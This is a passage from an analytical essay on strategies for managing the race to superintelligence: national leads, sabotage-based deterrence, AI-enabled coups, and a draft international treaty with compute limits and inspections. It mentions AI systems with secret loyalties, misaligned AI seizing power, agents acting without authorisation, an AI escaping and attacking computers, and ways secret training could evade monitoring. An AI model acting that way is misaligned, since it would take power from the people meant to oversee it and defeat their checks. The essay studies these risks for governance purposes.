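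| | Aschenbrenner | Amodei |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | A project under the American government, with democratic allies | A coalition of democracies |
| What the lead is for | Time for alignment, then limits on superintelligence that the United States enforces | Military superiority, and benefits to share with countries that join |
| Expected response of rivals | Theft and racing, perhaps an attack, then a deal once they have clearly lost | Growing isolation, then acceptance of the same bargain as everybody else |

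The two plans are similar, but Amodei's relies more on attracting other countries. A small country might join just for the medicine. Amodei recommended an entente again in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay on the risks of AI. The Decoder reports that his central demand is that democracies use AI only in ways that don't make them more like their autocratic adversaries. Current Affairs, a left-wing magazine, replied that the essay's view of international relations was shockingly simplistic, with good democracies on one side and bad autocracies on the other. It also objected to arming a government that had just invaded another country.

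In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the MIT physicist Max Tegmark argued that the strategy is against American interests whatever one thinks of China. He believes that nobody knows how to control the AGI that the winner would build. If he is right, neither country would control it, and a two-year lead would be of almost no use. Aschenbrenner accepts that alignment is unsolved, but he considers such a lead very valuable because he expects a leader with time to spare to solve alignment during the intelligence explosion. The two therefore disagree more about how hard alignment is than about China.

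Another criticism of *Situational Awareness* is that it helps bring about the race it predicts. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a forum post of July 2024, draws on Nathan Sears, who studied how states responded to existential threats in the twentieth century. Sears thought states had failed to remove those threats because they treated each one as a matter of national defence rather than a danger to humanity. A forecast that a government project is inevitable encourages officials to start one, and encourages Chinese officials to respond with their own. So far, though, governments have not closely followed the course Aschenbrenner predicted. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach found the forecasts more convincing on computing and energy than on politics, where commercial deals and looser export controls ran against the security response Aschenbrenner expected.

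### Why the losing side should accept

Both plans end with rivals coming to terms, which Aschenbrenner says they will do as soon as they know they cannot win. But a state that is about to lose permanently also has its strongest reason to attack. Aschenbrenner notes that there will be "a big incentive" to disable the enemy's computers before the enemy has pulled irreversibly ahead, and he hopes the offer of a deal will prevent such an attack.

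The deal has a weakness common in wars and treaties, which is that once the United States is dominant, China can do nothing if the United States breaks its promises. Suppose, with invented figures, that Chinese leaders value the present balance of power at 100, total subjection at 0, a deal that the Americans honour at 60, and a failed attack at −50. If they think there is an even chance that the Americans will keep their word, the deal is worth 30 to them, and an attack is better if it has more than a 53% chance of restoring the balance. If they are 90% sure of the Americans, the attack needs more than a 69% chance. The example shows that trust in the winner matters as much as the size of the lead. An offer made early, while China could still walk away, would be easier to believe, but the United States would have to concede more.

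Neither a lead nor a coalition is a pivotal act by Arbital's definition. If the leader does nothing with its advantage, others catch up and can still destroy the world. Only the enforcement in Aschenbrenner's plan might qualify, because a country that could find and stop every dangerous project for as long as necessary would have ended the acute risk period. That country would also have done far more than Yudkowsky's rule of minimality allows, because Aschenbrenner wants billions of superintelligent agents to rebuild the armed forces.

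The entente fits the definition less well, because it changes which countries are strongest, and a democracy can build a misaligned AGI as easily as anyone else. If every country eventually joined and the members agreed on strict safety rules, the coalition would be something like Critch's pivotal process, but the protection would come from the rules.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI (quoted in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, 2025). The most detailed attack on this idea came four months later from AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. Like the commission, all three think of AI as a matter of national security.

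Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that China would have reason to stop such a project before its outcome was known. If the Americans lost control of their AI, everyone would be in danger, including the Chinese, and if they kept control, they could dominate China. A huge complex in the desert would be easy to see from space, and a large fraction of the best researchers are Chinese nationals. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) adds that a project built with existing supply chains might install Chinese sabotage devices in its own data centres, and that moving production to the United States would take years.

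The same reasoning applies in the other direction, and Hendrycks and his co-authors call the result mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the condition in which neither nuclear power can attack without being destroyed in return. Under MAIM, each state knows that the others will disable any attempt to build a superintelligence for its own dominance. They could respond in five stages:

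1. Spies read the developers' messages and learn what to target.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly damage the work, for example by corrupting the training data or making chips fail more often.
3. Hackers openly attack a data centre, its cooling or its power supply.
4. Missiles or saboteurs physically destroy data centres or power plants.
5. The state threatens or attacks things that have nothing to do with AI.

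Building a data centre underground would not help much. Construction would take three to five times as long as for an ordinary one, the project would cost several hundred billion dollars, and enemies could sabotage the site before it was finished. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree not to build data centres this way. The United States and the Soviet Union made a similar agreement in 1972, when they limited missile defences so that each would remain vulnerable to the other.

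How likely sabotage must be to deter a state depends on how the state sees the alternatives. Suppose it values a monopoly on superintelligence at 100, losing control at −1,000, a sabotaged project at −20, and never trying at 0. If it thinks it has a chance k of losing control, a project that nobody disturbs is worth

V = 100(1 − k) − 1,000k,

and sabotage deters it if the chance of sabotage is above V/(V + 20).

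| Chance of losing control, in the state's own opinion | Chance of sabotage needed to deter it |
|---|---|
| 0% | 83% |
| 1% | 82% |
| 5% | 69% |
| 9% | 5% |
| 10% or more | None |

The threat of sabotage is hardly needed to deter a state that takes the danger of losing control of AI seriously, and it will stop a state that is confident in its engineers only if sabotage is very likely. Hendrycks and colleagues think control would probably fail if AI research became rapid and fully automated. They contrast the likely attitude of racing governments with that of Arthur Compton, a Manhattan Project physicist who would accept at most a three in a million chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere.

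The calculation also changes if the state believes that holding back would let a rival win. If a rival's win is worth −50, even a project that is certain to be sabotaged, at −20, is better than not trying. MAIM therefore depends on each state being confident that it can stop its rival's project, as well as on the threat to its own.

### Red lines, hidden projects and escalation

Nuclear deterrence has a clear trigger, because everyone can tell whether a bomb has gone off, but a bid for superintelligence does not. Hendrycks and colleagues would draw the line between AI that assists human researchers and AI research that runs without people. But Cunningham and colleagues described a feedback loop that strengthens gradually, and a company can hand its research over to AI one task at a time. A state that waits for certainty may therefore act too late, while attacking earlier risks starting a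 conflict over an ordinary data centre.

The paper proposes making the stages of escalation known in advance and using the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections. Inspectors could then distinguish data centres that serve ordinary customers from those building something dangerous. States would not want foreign engineers to read their code, so the inspector might be an AI that reports only whether the site is following the rules. This would narrow the problem, but someone would still have to write those rules.

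A hidden project is harder to deter than an open one. If a rival has an 80% chance of discovering a project and an 80% chance of disabling what it discovers, its chance of stopping the project is 64%, slightly too low to deter the state that sees a 5% danger. Hendrycks and colleagues expect discovery to be easy, since one unknown flaw in a phone or an office messaging program may be enough to spy on a company, and satellites can spot large data centres. They also observe that any one rival can disable the project. With two independent rivals, each with a 64% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 87%.

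But if any rival can sabotage a project on its own, the most suspicious one decides whether an attack happens, so the unilateralist's curse applies to the saboteurs. Having more rivals makes it harder to complete a dangerous project, but also raises the chance that someone attacks a harmless one. Better algorithms may also let a future developer work in a building too small for satellites to spot. The paper suggests that AI inspections might still work then, but only if states have already agreed to let the inspectors in.

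The danger of escalation depends on which kinds of sabotage remain possible. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if projects become very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles is left, which is dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to prepare more cyberattacks so that they never need missiles, and to build data centres far from cities in case missiles are used anyway.

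Secrecy can also undermine deterrence. Training runs often go wrong for no obvious reason, so a hacker can ruin one without leaving clear signs. This avoids a diplomatic crisis, but engineers who blame a bug will fix it and start again, and their government learns nothing about what its rivals are prepared to do. Deterrence requires states to know that their rivals are ready to attack, even if each attack is deniable.

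Hendrycks and colleagues deny recommending attacks on anyone, and compare their work to the study of nuclear deterrence during the Cold War. They contrast MAIM with Aschenbrenner's call for a monopoly and with Yudkowsky's pivotal act, in which a group, possibly not a state, melts all the graphics processors. MAIM would use methods that states already have. If it could end the acute risk period, Yudkowsky would be wrong that ending it requires a dangerous AI.

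It could not do so by itself, because a sabotaged project can start again. In the paper's forecast, the standoff does not last for decades. States grow rich from ordinary AI in the meantime, become friendlier, and eventually develop superintelligence together, slowly and with very little tolerance for risk. Success therefore depends on that last stage, which the paper covers in much less detail than sabotage.

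### The American monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The United States faced something like this choice during the four years when it alone had atomic bombs. It tried to use its position to bring the weapon under international control, and in June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented its plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage all dangerous atomic work, starting with the mines, and would inspect every country. No state could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working.

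The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and would not give up its veto. In its view, the plan meant opening the country to foreign inspectors and stopping its own research while the Americans kept their weapons until the end. In December the United Nations commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it was never put into effect. Aschenbrenner's deal follows the same order, with the leader offering to share the benefits but keeping the weapon until the end.

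Some people wanted to use force instead. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, even the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes. He mostly proposed an ultimatum, under which the Soviet Union would accept international control or face war. In 1950, after the American nuclear monopoly had ended, the US navy secretary gave a speech suggesting that the country start a war to compel cooperation for peace. President Truman's government disowned the speech.

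The United States had several reasons for not attacking the Soviet Union while it alone had the bomb. It had only about ten bombs in 1946 and was sending its soldiers home, while the Soviet army could have overrun western Europe. Even after a victory, somebody would have had to occupy an enormous country and watch it indefinitely. Many Americans also thought an unprovoked attack would be wrong, and officials believed they had plenty of time. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union might need twenty years to build a bomb, but it took four with the help of spies.

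Aschenbrenner would reply that superintelligence would remove the military obstacles, since its owner could disarm an enemy with few casualties. He may be right, but a government might still be unwilling to strike, and it might not know how long its lead would last. If the lead lasted only months, the government would have to decide much faster than Truman did.

He also cites the nuclear precedent, and the United States did help create a lasting regime that offered peaceful atomic energy to countries that gave up the bomb. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty dates from 1968, when five countries already had bombs, and the Soviet Union was one of its main sponsors. Two rivals that could destroy each other made that agreement, and their situation was closer to MAIM than to a decisive American lead.

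Some of the historical evidence also counts against MAIM. The paper asserts that states will act to stop a rival from gaining a monopoly, yet the Soviet Union never attacked the American bomb programme, and the United States seriously considered crippling China's in the early 1960s but let it succeed. The best example in MAIM's favour is Stuxnet, a computer program that secretly damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. However, it only delayed the Iranian programme, and Iran was much weaker than the countries suspected of the attack.

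### The same tools for a coup

A state that could stop every dangerous AI project abroad could also do what it liked at home. In 2025 Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought examined how a small group might use AI to seize power, even in a democracy. People who attempt a coup normally need soldiers, officials and engineers, any of whom may refuse or expose the plot. This need for cooperation is one of the oldest protections against tyranny, and AI that can replace most of those people removes it. If each member of a conspiracy has an independent 1% chance of exposing it, a plot of a thousand people stays secret about once in 23,000 attempts (0.99^1000), and a plot of ten about nine times in ten.

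The Forethought researchers described three dangers. A head of state or a company could staff an institution with AI systems loyal to one person. Someone could give AI systems a secret loyalty that persists after others, such as the army, start to rely on them. A few people could also have sole access to superior AI abilities, such as planning and hacking. A secret project far ahead of everyone else creates this third danger by design.

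Aschenbrenner sees part of this problem. He thinks the heads of a company with superintelligence might be able to overthrow the American government, and he wants a government project because laws, courts and generals who refuse illegal orders have restrained the state for centuries. But he also warns that a dictator could have a robotic army that always obeys. An American president with such an army would not need the generals either. Moving the project from a company to the government replaces one possible usurper with another, and the traditional restraints help only as long as the government needs people to carry out its orders.

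A reader of *AI-enabled coups*, the forum version of the Forethought report, argued that a coup, whoever starts it, may also raise the chance of an AI takeover. People who use AI to seize power must trust it with a great deal and cannot easily use other people to monitor it, so a misaligned system could take power for itself.

The Forethought researchers propose that developers train AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, and that independent experts check the systems for secret loyalties. They say companies should share their most powerful systems with several bodies that can watch one another, so that no leader has sole use of them. They also say governments should require military AI to obey the law and should not let one person control all of it.

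Some of these safeguards would also hinder a pivotal act. An AI that refuses to help anyone seize power illegally may refuse to break into foreign data centres, and a plan that needs the consent of several institutions is slower and harder to keep secret. In Yudkowsky's view, that could mean losing the only chance to save everyone. But if a project succeeded without such checks, nobody outside it could force its leaders to give up power, so the safeguards have to be in place before the project gains its decisive lead.

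## 2023 to 2026: an international halt in place of a pivotal act

A pivotal act and a decisive national lead both require somebody to build a very powerful AI before anyone else does. The alternative is for nobody to build one until people know how to do it safely. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, observed that people who feared extinction from AI had hardly considered this. In her caricature, they spend fifteen years trying to design a godlike AI of perfect goodness, give up because it is too hard, and then refuse to try stopping the dangerous kind because that would mean coordinating a lot of people.

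She had no firm view on whether anyone should slow AI research, though her first guess was "probably". Her main complaint was that researchers enthusiastically took on enormous difficulties in alignment but treated much vaguer difficulties in politics as a reason to stop thinking.

### Whether AI is an arms race

Grace gave examples of valuable technologies that people have held back out of caution. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Hardly any country pursues human cloning or the genetic modification of babies, even without a treaty, and China imprisoned a scientist who edited babies' genes. These cases show that a technology's value does not make it inevitable. They are weaker evidence that AGI can be held back, because the world can tolerate an occasional cloned baby, whereas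 Yudkowsky thinks one misaligned AGI would be enough to kill everyone.

Grace also doubted that AI developers are in an ordinary arms race. In her simplest game, two players have ten units of wealth each. Building a weapon costs one unit, and a player who builds alone takes everything the other has. Each player does better by building, whatever the other does. Now suppose that if anybody builds, there is a probability p that both players lose everything. A player who builds alone can expect

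9(1 − p) − 11p = 9 − 20p,

and a player who holds back while the other also holds back gets zero. If the other player builds, joining in gives −1 − 10p, and holding back gives −10. Grace worked out the case where p is 50%, but the same payoffs cover every level of risk:

| Chance that building destroys everything | Best choice if the rival holds back | Best choice if the rival builds |
|---|---|---|
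| Below 45% | Build | Build |
| 45% to 90% | Hold back | Build |
| Above 90% | Hold back | Hold back |

In the middle row, each player wants to do whatever the other does, so two players who can see each other holding back have no reason to cheat. The payoffs are invented, and extinction is surely much worse than losing ten units. If extinction means losing a hundred units, the 45% in the table falls to about 8%, and the middle row covers most of the range that experts argue about. The 90% figure does not change, because a player who holds back dies anyway if the rival's AI destroys the world. Reliable information about what the rival is doing may therefore matter more than threats.

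A government that puts the risk at 2% will still want to build, though Grace's more elaborate models give it some reason to hesitate. In one, misaligned AGI has only a 7% chance of causing doom and the rival spends nothing on safety, yet the best choice is to spend everything on safety and give up all hope of winning. This is because she assumed that half the benefit of the safety work also reaches the rival. She warned that small changes in such assumptions can reverse the answer.

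### Why MIRI changed course

Yudkowsky wrote in *AGI Ruin* that the world cannot simply decide not to build AGI. But a year later, in 2023, MIRI made its first priority seeking an international agreement to halt progress towards AI more intelligent than people. It put public communication second and gave its own research a lower priority than before.

MIRI had two reasons. The first was that it had lost most of its remaining hope that anyone would solve alignment in time. Its leaders had already judged in 2020 that the research programme they began in 2017 had largely failed, and GPT-4 was then more capable than some of the staff expected. The second was that the public had reacted better than MIRI predicted. Yudkowsky's TIME article calling for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs was the magazine's most-read page for a week, and the majority leader opened a US Senate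 forum by asking the guests how likely they thought doom was.

MIRI still thought an international agreement was very unlikely to save the world, but it considered every other plan even less likely to succeed. If governments would not agree to a halt yet, it wanted them to build an "off switch", meaning the legal powers and technical means to stop dangerous projects later. At least one staff member disagreed with the new priorities, arguing that research was MIRI's main strength and that evidence aimed at government scientists and laboratories would achieve more than a public campaign.

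Yudkowsky and Soares put the case to a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The book argues that superintelligence built with anything like present methods and understanding would cause human extinction. If that is right, whoever builds superintelligence first will not control it and so cannot use it to carry out a pivotal act.

MIRI does not want the halt to last forever, and would regard a future without superintelligence as an enormous tragedy. Yudkowsky and Soares hope people will use the time to make themselves more intelligent, perhaps by copying human brains onto computers, and that these smarter people will then solve alignment. The halt would come first and people would make the copies without an AGI, unlike in Arbital's example of the fifty copied researchers. This provides a plan for using the delay, which Raymond Arnold had found missing from many proposals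 to buy time. But the technology may be many decades away, and the halt would have to last until it arrived.

### The draft treaty

In November 2025 MIRI's governance researchers published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft agreement with a commentary on each article. It defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Since nobody can tell in advance which training run will produce such a system, the draft limits the computing power used in training, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations on a chip).

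| Size of the training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | The developer submits its code and data, uses only approved techniques, and waits for written permission from American and Chinese inspectors on the site |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |

These limits are strict. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the best available in 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, three times the maximum. People could keep using the models they already had, and the treaty's technical body could make exceptions for work such as medicine or self-driving cars.

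A state could evade limits on training by training in secret, so most of the draft concerns chips. Within 120 days, every member would have to find and register every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, and move it to a declared facility open to inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Private owners could keep their chips. Inspectors would check what the chips were doing, using cameras, measurements of electricity use and reruns of declared work. They might also limit the speed of the connections between chips, since training a model needs much faster connections than running one. A facility would have to switch off its chips if inspectors could not establish what it was doing.

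New chips are fairly easy to track because so few companies can make them. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures around 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch firm ASML builds all the machines that print their finest patterns. Chips already in use are harder to find. Scher and colleagues think governments can easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100.

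The draft also restricts research on better training methods, training spread over many sites, and faster chips. About 5,000 people work on the technical side of the leading AI companies, and perhaps a few hundred are essential. Officials would interview such people, track where they work, and place auditors in some organisations. Anyone who reported a violation could claim asylum in another member state.

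The United States and China would form the governing council, though they could admit other countries. Its decisions would need the agreement of both. That may be the only arrangement the two would accept, but it would let either country block a surprise inspection of its own territory, because the council must approve such inspections by consensus. The other country would then have to rely on its spies and infer from the refusal that something was being hidden.

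Inspections can deter secret building without catching every attempt. In Grace's first game with a 10% risk of doom, a player gains seven units by building secretly while the other holds back. If a player who is caught loses only the one unit it spent, inspectors must stop 88% of attempts to make cheating pointless. If sanctions take away a further 20 units, stopping a quarter of attempts is enough.

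### States that refuse

A halt by the United States alone might last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. Scher and colleagues estimate that a halt by the United States and China, without enforcement elsewhere, would last a couple of years before someone else caught up. They expect most governments to join once the two leading powers have, partly because only members could buy AI chips.

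If a state still tried to build a superintelligence, members would begin with sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If these failed or would take too long, any member could take what the draft calls "Protective Actions", including cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. That member would have to publish its reasons, keep to what was necessary and proportionate, and stop when the danger was over. It could not annex territory or use the threat as an excuse to change a government. Other members would promise not to retaliate.

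These are largely the same methods as in deterrence by sabotage, but under rules that states have agreed on in advance, which should make it harder to mistake a limited strike for the start of a war. The rules bind only the states that signed, so a nuclear-armed country outside the treaty might treat the bombing of its data centres like any other bombing. The unilateralist's curse applies to members, as it does to saboteurs. The council reviews each strike only afterwards, and because it needs consensus, it would find it hard to condemn an attack by either of its founding members.

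### How much policing a halt needs

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom examined how much control a civilisation might need to survive its own inventions. He compared inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large factories, but if physics had allowed anyone to make them at home from common materials, some people would have used them, and cities could not have survived for long.

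According to the hypothesis, if technology keeps advancing, people will eventually draw a black ball that will very probably devastate civilisation unless the world has left its "semi-anarchic" condition. In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing acts that nearly everyone condemns, and nothing reliably stops states from harming one another. Bostrom's two general remedies are preventive policing, which stops people before they act, and global governance, which does the same for states. In his most extreme illustration, everybody wears a device that continuously films and records them, software looks for signs that they are making a weapon, and officers step in if it finds any. He acknowledged that such a system would be terrible in the hands of a tyrant.

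A dangerous technology requires less policing when it takes more equipment to build. As long as a superintelligence requires thousands of specialised chips, inspectors can monitor data centres, much as they now monitor nuclear plants, and leave everyone else alone. If an ordinary computer were enough, only something like Bostrom's device could enforce a halt. The treaty's restrictions on research put thousands of researchers under supervision, and are meant to keep superintelligence from becoming possible on ordinary computers, whose billions of owners would then have to be supervised too.

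A pivotal act is the other way to avoid permanent policing, or at least looks like one:

| | Destroying all graphics processors | The draft treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The group that controls the first suitable AGI | The United States and China, then the other members |
| Who consents | Nobody outside the group | Members, but not the states they act against |
| What happens to useful chips | The AI destroys them | Owners keep them, under inspection |
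| What it depends on | An AI that could kill everyone and does not | Officials, spies and inspectors who do their jobs |
| How long it lasts | Until somebody makes new chips, unless the AI keeps watch | As long as the members enforce it, perhaps for decades |

The treaty is better than a pivotal act on consent and on the risk of a single fatal error. The two differ less on surveillance than they seem to, because an AI that destroyed every processor once would leave factories and engineers behind. It would have to detect when somebody started again and return each time. Yudkowsky had this in mind when he asked Critch who would control the drones. The treaty at least settles many of the questions he raised. Foreign inspectors would enter the data centres, sanctions would come before bombing, and governments would control any bombs used.

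Scher and colleagues also considered dismantling the existing chips and the factories that make them, a legal and orderly version of burning the processors. A state that broke the treaty might then need ten years or more to rebuild, giving others plenty of time to intervene. They decided against it because they thought inspectors could keep the chips under control, and destroying the chips would cause the world to lose all their benefits.

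### Objections to the halt

Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster that anyone could keep without inspection, would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach the banned level of 10^24. Someone could secretly link ten such clusters and reach the banned level in about ten weeks, if linking them caused no slowdown. The draft forbids this, but inspectors would have to detect it. Large secret projects are easier to detect because they use a lot of electricity and involve many people who might talk. A few researchers working on an entirely different kind of AI with ordinary computers might give no sign at all, and Scher and colleagues concede that this would be hard to detect.

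Better algorithms are a more predictable threat. The computing power needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling to a third every year. At that rate, the largest unmonitored cluster soon becomes enough to do what the treaty bans at the start:

| Years after the treaty begins | FLOP needed to match an original run of 10^24 | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 2 years |
| 1 | 3 × 10^23 | 8 months |
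| 2 | 10^23 | 12 weeks |
| 4 | 10^22 | 9 days |
| 5 | 4 × 10^21 | 3 days |

By the fifth year, the developer would not have to ask for permission. If restrictions on research slowed algorithmic improvement to 20% a year, this would take about 25 years. Officials could also lower the limits as algorithms improved, but they would then have to watch smaller and smaller clusters, and a sudden discovery would leave them no time to lower the limits. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computing power needed by a factor of about seven, which is nearly two years of ordinary progress at once.

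Scher and colleagues therefore want the halt to start soon. Once an existing AI can do much of the research needed to build a better one, inspectors would have to control what people use models for as well as how they train them, which is far more intrusive. This argument also weakens their own proposal, because AI has improved since they wrote the draft. The 2026 experiments with automated alignment researchers used a model that can already design training methods and write the code for them.

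Carlsmith and others would rather use such models to solve alignment and shorten the halt. Scher and colleagues concede that this might work if done much more cautiously than companies now operate, but they share Carlsmith's worry that any AI able to help may already be too dangerous. They want a halt that could last decades, because leaders can end a long halt early if the research goes well but may find it harder to extend a short one.

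Governments could also use the monitoring, and the power to decide what scientists may study, to oppress people. Supporters of a halt reply that racing is worse, because if a company builds an aligned superintelligence under present conditions, between one and ten people might control it. That is a serious danger, as the Forethought researchers argued in their study of coups. But it arises only if somebody can align a superintelligence, which MIRI thinks nobody is about to do. The reply is therefore aimed at people more optimistic than MIRI, who may also expect laws and competition to restrain the company that wins the race.

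The halt could also fail by never ending. The draft suggests it might end after researchers have solved alignment problems reliably for years, experts agree that their methods work, and a single, internationally monitored project is ready to proceed with care. But the council needs consensus, so either founding member could block any relaxation of the limits. If one always did and the treaty held, the result would be what Bostrom called permanent stagnation.

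Finally, people would go without whatever more advanced AI could have given them, including cures for diseases that will kill many people now alive. At the death rate in Bostrom's 2026 model, about 47% of people now alive would survive a thirty-year halt. If only existing people count, and superintelligence would give the survivors very long lives, the halt has to roughly double the chance of a good outcome to be worthwhile. That is easy if the chance is close to zero without a halt, as Yudkowsky thinks, but impossible if it is already 80%. Counting future generations would make a far longer halt acceptable, as in Bostrom's 2003 argument.

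### What companies and governments did in 2026

Scher and colleagues admitted there was no political will for their treaty and proposed reaching it in stages, starting with building trust and sharing information. The events of 2026 made a slowdown an ordinary political issue, and they are best judged by whether they changed anyone's reasons to race.

The letter *Pacing the Frontier* and Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* were public appeals that could influence opinion but could not oblige a rival to slow down. The accord between the White House and leading AI companies was voluntary, so a company that broke it would risk embarrassment more than punishment. Companies announced pauses in training after their AI agents had acted without authorisation. They gave up time and money, but their pauses did not bind anyone else. A company that pauses alone gives its competitors more reason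 to continue, and it can resume whenever it chooses.

An agreement between governments could change this, and in September 2026 the United States and China announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The dialogue is not specifically about the kind of system MIRI wants to ban, because the Trump administration now uses "super intelligence", or SI, for artificial intelligence in general (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China welcomed it as an "important pathway" for advancing AI, which does not suggest a slowdown (Anadolu Agency, 2026, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*).

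Treasury secretary Scott Bessent described the plans in a speech, which Sputnik reported on 11 November in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). The two countries would share good practice on testing advanced models before release and set up a direct channel to warn each other of serious incidents. The channel is the part most likely to change behaviour. If an American AI escaped and attacked Chinese computers, a prompt warning could keep China from mistaking this for a deliberate American attack. But the channel would not give either country a reason to train smaller models.

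Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep people involved in any military decision that AI makes. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this. Even a written promise would be hard to verify, since an inspector cannot easily see whether an officer weighed a machine's advice or merely approved it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to depend on AI recommendations unless governments define which decisions humans must make. The promise also does not limit how capable an AI either country may build.

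Trump said that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". In the same week, Frudd reports, Trump told journalists that "whoever wins SI wins", and Bessent said the United States must stay ahead in the race. If a government believes this, it is in the top row of the table based on Grace's game, where building is the best choice whatever the rival does. Talks may still be useful in that case, but a halt would require inspections and penalties, and the measures Bessent described included neither.

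The alarm nevertheless spread to people building the technology. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, by then Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that he could hardly imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared his essay and called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. She would need the support of a president who, according to VOA, opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. MIRI's treaty would need that support too, because it is global regulation and cannot begin without the United States.
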